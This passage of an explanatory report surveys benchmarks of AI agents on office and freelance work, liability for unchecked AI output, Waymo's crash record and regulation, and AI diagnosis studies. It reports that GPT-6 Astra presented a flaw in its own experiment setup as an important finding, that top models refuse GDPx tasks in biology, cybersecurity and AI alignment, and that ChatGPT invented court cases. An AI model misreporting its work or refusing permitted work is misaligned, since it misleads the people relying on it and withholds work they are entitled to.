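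Better models probably explain most of the sixfold rise, but the test conditions also improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour for each project and little of the software they needed. In July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision. Opus 4.8 scored about half as much as Fable 5 under much the same conditions, so the conditions cannot explain the whole increase. Fable 5 had a larger budget than Opus 4.8, $150 a project compared with $50, because it costs more to run. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

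At that price, an agent that fails often can cost more than a freelancer. If a client gave every project to Fable 5 and each attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950, against the freelancers' average of $633. Many attempts cost less than the cap, so $950 is an upper limit on the agent's cost, but it excludes the client's time. By the formula above, using the agent for an average project saves labour only if checking its work takes less than about four and a half hours.

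Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings, "autoflation", that assumes this problem does not arise. For each project, it counts the cost of the freelancer or of any AI agent that succeeded, whichever is cheaper, and ignores the cost of failed attempts. A client could save that much only by knowing in advance which projects the AI would get right.

Checking the work is also difficult for AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the rate from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 per cent, more than twice the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture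 was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent on GDPval. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails, so the higher figure doesn't show that the grading was more reliable. Two graders who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree 94 per cent of the time.

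### Specialist tasks and one company's own work

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Its 480 tasks take an expert about two hours each. One is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include duplicates, half-finished work and papers about other clients. An AI judge marks the answer against a list of facts it should contain. The best score in February 2026 was 30 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6, and by September it had risen to 75.5 per cent.

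The research firm SemiAnalysis launched a harder test, GDPx, at the start of November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields in which they expect companies to pay most for the best models, and left out government, insurance and real estate. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12 per cent. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4 per cent (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The best models sometimes refuse tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment for safety reasons, and each refusal lowers the score. Counting refusals this way is fair to customers who need the work done, but it makes the score a poor measure of ability.

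Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Yet a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

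In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

The models in Hong's November test, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short. However, these tests leave out some tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the tests even as staff hand over more of their work.

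### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Work | What the score measures | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, about 7 hours each | Comparisons with a professional that AI wins or ties | 47.6% (2025), 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Projects that a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
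| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, about 2 hours each | Success against a list of required facts | 30% (February 2026), 75.5% (September 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | Success on tasks chosen to be very hard | 12% and 19.3% (November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | 11 tasks from its staff's work | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% (October 2026) |

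Much of the variation in scores remains even when the model is the same. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and 30 per cent on APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham thought it might well score above 74 per cent on GDPval, because Artificial Analysis ranked it clearly ahead of a version of GPT-5.2.

Task length does not explain much of the difference, although the freelance projects take people about four times as long as the GDPval tasks. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest of the three sets, but Opus 4.6 probably did worse on them than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So METR's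 time horizon, which works reasonably well for software, does not fit this mixture of work.

The kind of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or slides, which models handle well. The freelance projects are weighted heavily towards animation, 3D design and sound, partly because Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. For that reason they left out back-end programming, which AI is good at. A sample with more code and less animation would presumably have given a higher automation rate.

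Results also depend on how complete the instructions are. GDPval put everything relevant into the request, and found that models did worse when some of it was removed. APEX-Agents hides the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather context for itself. But the freelance briefs are about as complete as GDPval's requests, so missing information cannot explain the low scores on freelance work.

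The same work can get very different scores depending on the pass mark. Suppose a contract review has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The model scores 95 per cent if graders give credit for each requirement, but 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, if they accept only a perfect review. In Epoch AI's October results, the same pieces of work scored 65 per cent on requirements met and zero on whether a manager would accept them as they stood. GDPx by default grades law and finance tasks only as right or wrong, and at launch almost every model scored exactly zero in both fields. Two months earlier, the best score on APEX-Agents' law, banking and consulting tasks had reached 75.5 per cent.

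Some test makers in those fields also chose tasks for their difficulty. Mercor used AI models to help make its tasks harder, and SemiAnalysis wanted finance tasks that the best models of late 2026 would fail at least four times out of five. Low scores at launch are therefore partly a result of the tests' design, and they are better evidence of which model is ahead than of how much of a banker's work AI can do.

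Finally, the graders differ. An expert who sees two unlabelled documents may prefer the better-looking one. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index knows which work is the freelancer's and treats it as the reference, which could count against the AI. AI judges are cheap enough to grade every new model, but the bathroom example shows that they can miss a serious fault. They are more reliable on APEX-Agents, where most answers are text and the judge only has to check for particular facts.

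A business deciding what to delegate will learn most from the test closest to its own work and its own standard for accepting that work. A firm that needs first drafts of memos can learn something from GDPval, while the freelance projects are more relevant to an animation studio. Neither business should average the two results.

### From tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do a whole job. In each task, the agent receives one request, works alone and hands over the result. The tests mostly leave out other parts of an employee's work, such as asking what a request means, learning that the client has changed her mind, and keeping other projects and the company's policies in mind.

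The account manager in the medical equipment task, for instance, receives a clear request and a price list. In a real company, she might first have to work out whether the client is serious, or remember that a colleague promised a discount in March. Someone who wants an AI to write the quote has to find these things out and put them in the prompt. The time this takes is part of the cost of using AI, but none of the scores include it.

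The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client (Mazeika and colleagues). Many freelancers spend a good part of their week finding clients, agreeing what they want and revising drafts, so the index does not cover all of their work. But freelancers sell whole projects, so for some freelance work, an agent that completes a project has arguably done the job.

AI could also displace workers without doing anyone's whole job. If five analysts each spend 60 per cent of their time on tasks that AI can do, a firm might reorganise the remaining work and keep two or three of them. Brand and Burnham's argument does not rule this out. They expect high scores to change work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

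### Who answers for delegated work

The cases below show what happens when people delegate work to AI and don't check it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injured knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and got back court decisions that did not exist. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed a filing that cited the decisions, which he had not read. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, the pair filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 fine on both men and their firm. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

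Courts have taken the same view when someone other than the lawyer who filed the work used the AI. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a 2025 case in the High Court in London, the client had done the research himself with AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 cases put to the court did not exist. The judges referred his solicitor to the profession's regulator, because a lawyer cannot leave the accuracy of legal research to a client. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, although only one had used ChatGPT. The judge doubted that fines were enough to stop lawyers from citing invented cases.

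Responsibility can also fall on firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one California firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers used it in a brief without checking the citations. The retired judge handling the dispute found the cited cases persuasive until he tried to look them up. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs but did not penalise any individual lawyer.

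Later that year, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. But it did not make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because their lawyers had failed to notice the fabrications.

Consultants answer to clients under a contract instead of to a judge, but a similar principle applied to Deloitte Australia. In 2025 the firm delivered a report to the Australian government for about A$440,000. The report covered a computer system that helps penalise benefit claimants who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte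 corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

In all these cases, the duty stayed with whoever submitted the work, and nobody had to decide whether ChatGPT had meant to deceive. A lawyer already has a duty to the court, and a consultant to a client, and using a chatbot does not transfer that duty. The cases do not settle whether the developer is also responsible, because court rules on filings bind lawyers and no one in these disputes asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

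It is reasonable to hold the professionals responsible here because they could easily have prevented the harm. A lawyer can look up 20 citations in less than two hours, at five minutes each, so she has no good excuse for skipping the check. She has far more control over the outcome than the benefits caseworker with two hundred AI assessments to approve, or than PocketOS had over its coding agent.

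Other errors are much harder to find. Someone reviewing GPT-6 Astra's experiment would have had to examine the individual runs to learn that the "finding" came from a fault in the setup. If verifying a week's analysis means repeating most of it, a duty to check everything removes most of the benefit of delegating. Medicine has a related difficulty, because the standard of care may depend on when a doctor should trust an AI's judgement over their own.

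Whether a client can get a refund also depends on who delegates the work to the AI. The Australian government could ask for money back because it had hired Deloitte. If its own staff had asked the same model the same questions, they would have received the same invented references and probably had no one to ask for a refund, since AI companies' terms of use commonly disclaim the accuracy of their models' output. A professional's fee therefore pays partly for having someone who must correct mistakes. The average of $633 that clients paid freelancers included some of that protection, unlike the $150 budget for Fable 5.

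## Driving without a human driver

Driving allows a more direct comparison between AI and people than office work does, because performance can be measured by counting injuries, without graders. On city streets, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They also make some mistakes that few people would, and when one breaks a traffic law, there is no driver to fine.

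### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Waymo publishes both numbers for its cars and compares them with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same places. The comparison is fair only after several adjustments.

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars drive, but only 2.5 in Los Angeles, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for its cars. In its human crash rates, Waymo counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives most weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages.

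Human and Waymo crash rates also have to use the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Police records contain about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so comparing human crashes per human mile with Waymo's crashes per Waymo mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Driverless car companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore counts 100 human injury crashes for every 68 on record. Even without this correction, Waymo's cars would show about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent.

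Finally, the result depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Professional drivers might be a better match for a taxi service, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. But Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there at the time, too few to conclude much about injuries.

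### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, whereas average drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. That is 95 per cent fewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 85 to 99. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,024 expected of average drivers. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

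The advantage varies by type of crash. The ranges below allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Average drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94 to 98) |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) |
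| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90 to over 99) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63 to 92) |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because good driving does little to stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind.

Waymo's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. The main one, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers (interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries (interval 39 to 99 per cent). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles had already found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's mileage has grown almost fortyfold since that study, which has mainly made the estimate more certain and has barely changed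 Waymo's lead over human drivers.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher. The overall reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reports, mainly because it includes minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

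Insurance claims are closer to a measure of fault, since people claim against the party they blame. Waymo reports that, in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent car models. So better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the difference.

The reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can get the police report. It has recorded only three, and three more would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent. Some of the reduction may also be because Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. However, airbags inflate in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82 per cent. The results cover only Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage,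 so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates.

The cars still need some help from people. When a car can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a remote worker. This involves much less supervision than putting a driver in every car, but paying the remote workers is part of the cost of the service.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. The US has recently had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, one would expect about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If deaths happen at random, the chance of seeing none when three are expected is *e*^−3, or 5 per cent. So even a record of no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than average.

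The record isn't perfect, at least if it includes crashes that the car did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Once some deaths are possible, the distance needed is much longer. If *λ* is the human death rate per mile and *r* is the driverless rate as a fraction of it, a company has an 80 per cent chance of establishing the difference after about

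*n* = (1.96 + 0.84√*r*)² / (*λ*(1 − *r*)²)

miles. For cars that are 80 per cent less deadly than average, that is about 780 million miles. For cars that are 50 per cent less deadly it is 2.4 billion, and for cars that are 20 per cent less deadly, 17 billion.

Waymo drove about 215 million miles in the 17 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach 780 million in late 2029, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing. A proper comparison would also use the death rate on city streets, since the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Until that comparison is possible, the case that driverless cars save lives depends on the drop in serious injuries, which is good but indirect evidence.

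### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 cases of a Waymo illegally passing a school bus. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 and said a software update had already fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November the agency began investigating whether the fix had worked. It has also been investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

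Far more than 19 human drivers pass stopped school buses every day, but one who gets a ticket usually understands what to do next time. One correction fixed the faulty benefits program, but a system that learned to drive from data can be harder to correct, because its mistake may not come from any single line of code.

Freeways have caused more trouble. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them the following May. Cars had driven into construction zones, in some cases because the software prioritized avoiding another hazard, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. After the service resumed, eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. One car used the shoulder to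 try to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

None of these incidents caused a collision, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in mid-November, calling its service there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It issued another recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and it is still working on a fix for that problem (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

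The ban is compatible with a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are there. A car that drives among road workers at freeway speed could also kill several people at once, and 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence against that risk.

Using the same software to drive every car also means that many cars can fail together, whereas human drivers would respond to the same problem in different ways. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

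### Driver assistance and *Benavides v. Tesla*

Waymo's cars are more automated than the systems that most car owners can buy, so its record is not evidence about those systems. Engineers sort automation into levels. At Level 4, Waymo's level, the car does all the driving under certain conditions and nobody has to watch it. At Level 2, which includes Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to pay attention and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous, so attention drifts, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

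On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

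The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also blamed Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* mentions a promotional video, later found to have been staged, with a caption saying that the car was driving itself. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said the verdict condemned Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system" and not autonomous vehicles in general, according to CBT News.

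*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla's appeal. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and the brief says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, a product is judged by the technology available when it was made, and few cars then had the missing features. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have made cars stop for no reason and get hit from behind. The Chamber adds that nobody needs a warning that driving without looking is dangerous.

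Tesla's best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, since any car that responds to its driver's controls will sometimes be driven recklessly. Its argument about 2019 technology is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. That system would not have been available at the junction, and without it McGee might not have risked reaching for his phone. Florida's test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and drivers' overreliance on something called Autopilot was surely foreseeable.

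Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). She had earlier penalised Tesla for wilful violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

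### Two laws that name who answers

A jury could divide the fault in Key Largo because there was a driver to share it. For driverless cars, some legislators have decided in advance who should be responsible in the driver's place.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every car that the government authorises as self-driving to have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation. Someone who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user must still insure the car and take over when properly prompted. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is directly relevant to the complaint about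 Autopilot. Managers who hide safety information from the regulator can go to prison.

An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. When an insured self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or find a defect in the software.

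The British scheme is largely not yet in force. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to permit small pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Users-in-charge have no immunity until the Act takes effect, and no court has yet had to decide the limits of that immunity.

California's law came out of the difficulty of ticketing a car that has no driver. Police in San Bruno faced this problem in September 2025, when they stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn (Newsday). Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The officer may first tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must pass the notice on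 to the DMV but can dispute it, and under the statute a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

A notice is not a fine, and critics cited by Land Line complain that the law does not specify what happens to a company after it receives one. However, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed and location, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the freeway ban shows that it is willing to restrict where a company operates. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reported in October that the state will also fine companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

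So the notices serve more as evidence than as tickets. A person who ignores a road closure is fined, and other drivers can still use the freeway. When a few Waymos ignored closures, the whole fleet lost access, which seems proportionate because the same software was driving all of them.

### Which driver to compare with

How good a driverless car has to be depends on whether it is compared with average drivers, careful drivers or the best available driverless system. Suppose that over some distance average drivers would cause 100 serious crashes, careful drivers 50 and the best system 5. If a company's cars cause 20, they are much safer than careful drivers, but there would probably have been 15 fewer crashes if the company had used the best system.

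The average driver is the right benchmark for deciding whether to allow driverless cars, because the cars mostly replace average drivers. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But the average is a poor standard for liability. A driver with 30 blameless years still has to pay when she runs a red light and hits someone. If a good overall record excused particular mistakes, a company whose car hit a child beside a school bus could avoid paying by citing its cars' safety record with other pedestrians.

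For a particular crash, it makes more sense to ask what a careful driver would have done. The British Act sets its safety standard at the level of "careful and competent human drivers" or better. Waymo uses a similar standard in its own testing, a sober driver who is watching the danger, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. This is less of a problem in court, because a judge doesn't need a crash rate to decide that a careful driver would have stayed behind the school bus.

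Judging a driverless car against a careful human driver misses some cases. The car can see in several directions at once and react faster than any person, so it might hit someone whom no careful human could have avoided but a better system would have. Comparing it with the best available system would make the company liable for that crash and give it a reason to keep improving. Courts already do something similar in product liability cases when they consider whether a reasonable alternative design was available. But under this standard, every company except the leader could be liable for most of its crashes, even if its cars were far safer than human drivers. Some companies might then leave the market, and their passengers would go back to cars driven by people.

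Florida's rule limits that danger by judging a car against the technology that existed when it was made. The rule suits a car that is finished when it leaves the factory, but Waymo keeps changing its software after the car is built. A court could reasonably ask whether the company should have installed a better version before the crash. Courts may eventually ask human drivers why they were driving at all, and may sooner ask doctors why they declined to use a more accurate AI.

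## Diagnosis and prescribing

Given written case notes, AI models now diagnose as well as experienced doctors, and often better. Much of that advantage disappears when a patient or doctor has to get advice from the model and act on it. Courts have hardly begun to decide who is responsible when that goes wrong, or whether a doctor can be negligent for not using AI.

### Emergency patients on paper

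In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and in more than 80 per cent of cases said they could not tell. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

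| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 80% | 76% | 68% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, which is when staff know least about them. By the time patients were admitted, it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients, which could easily be chance.

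The journal Science published the study in April 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine. By then o1 was more than a year old, so the results probably understate what current models can do. But the model and the two physicians worked only from notes by staff who had seen the patients, and deciding what to look for and write down is a large part of diagnosis. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, which the study did not test. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good.

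### AI that interviews the patient

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gathers information directly from patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but stepped into three to clarify or correct something.

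Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included the final one, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. Its first choice was right for 55. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, and its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

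The clinicians had some advantages over AMIE. They could examine the patient and read the medical records, and they received a transcript of the AMIE conversation, though in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they had not had a chance to read it. But the comparison may have overstated AMIE's performance. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so AMIE could score well by agreeing with a clinician who was wrong. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone whom clinic staff had sent to emergency care, so it provides little evidence about whether AMIE would recognise an emergency.

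A newer version of AMIE talks to patients by video and guides them through parts of a physical examination. In one test, patients hold out both arms so that the examiner can see whether one drifts, a sign of weakness. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this version with ten primary care doctors on 100 scenarios played by actors. Other doctors rated AMIE at least as good as them at taking a history, diagnosing, planning treatment and examining the patient. The actors preferred the primary care doctors for rapport, even though those doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face.

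The scenarios left out many physical signs because actors played the patients, and an actor can fake a weak arm but not a heart murmur. They also left out children, hospital inpatients and skin conditions. AMIE had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotion and rapid movements, and no video system can feel a patient's abdomen. Together, the two studies support parity with primary care doctors in conversation and reasoning for common complaints, but not in all of a doctor's work.

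### When patients use a chatbot at home

Most people who ask AI about their symptoms use an ordinary chatbot without a doctor overseeing it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache during a night out. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

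When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without AI as for those users. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3 per cent of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than people without AI.

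The transcripts show two reasons why users missed the right answer. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models named 2.2 conditions on average, and only about a third of those were correct, so users still had to choose among them.

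Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the advice to lie down would have no doctor whose care a court could judge.

These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human users and the models of late 2026, but there is some related evidence. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of that failure to the test's exam-like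 format. The same paper also tested newer models on messages in the style of a patient, but these were written with the help of AI, so the test could not show what happens when real users leave out symptoms.

That is a serious omission, because Bean and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with AI-simulated ones. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants.

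*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after someone has turned the patient's story into a medical case. Doctors do this by taking a history, and much of diagnosis depends on it. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66.

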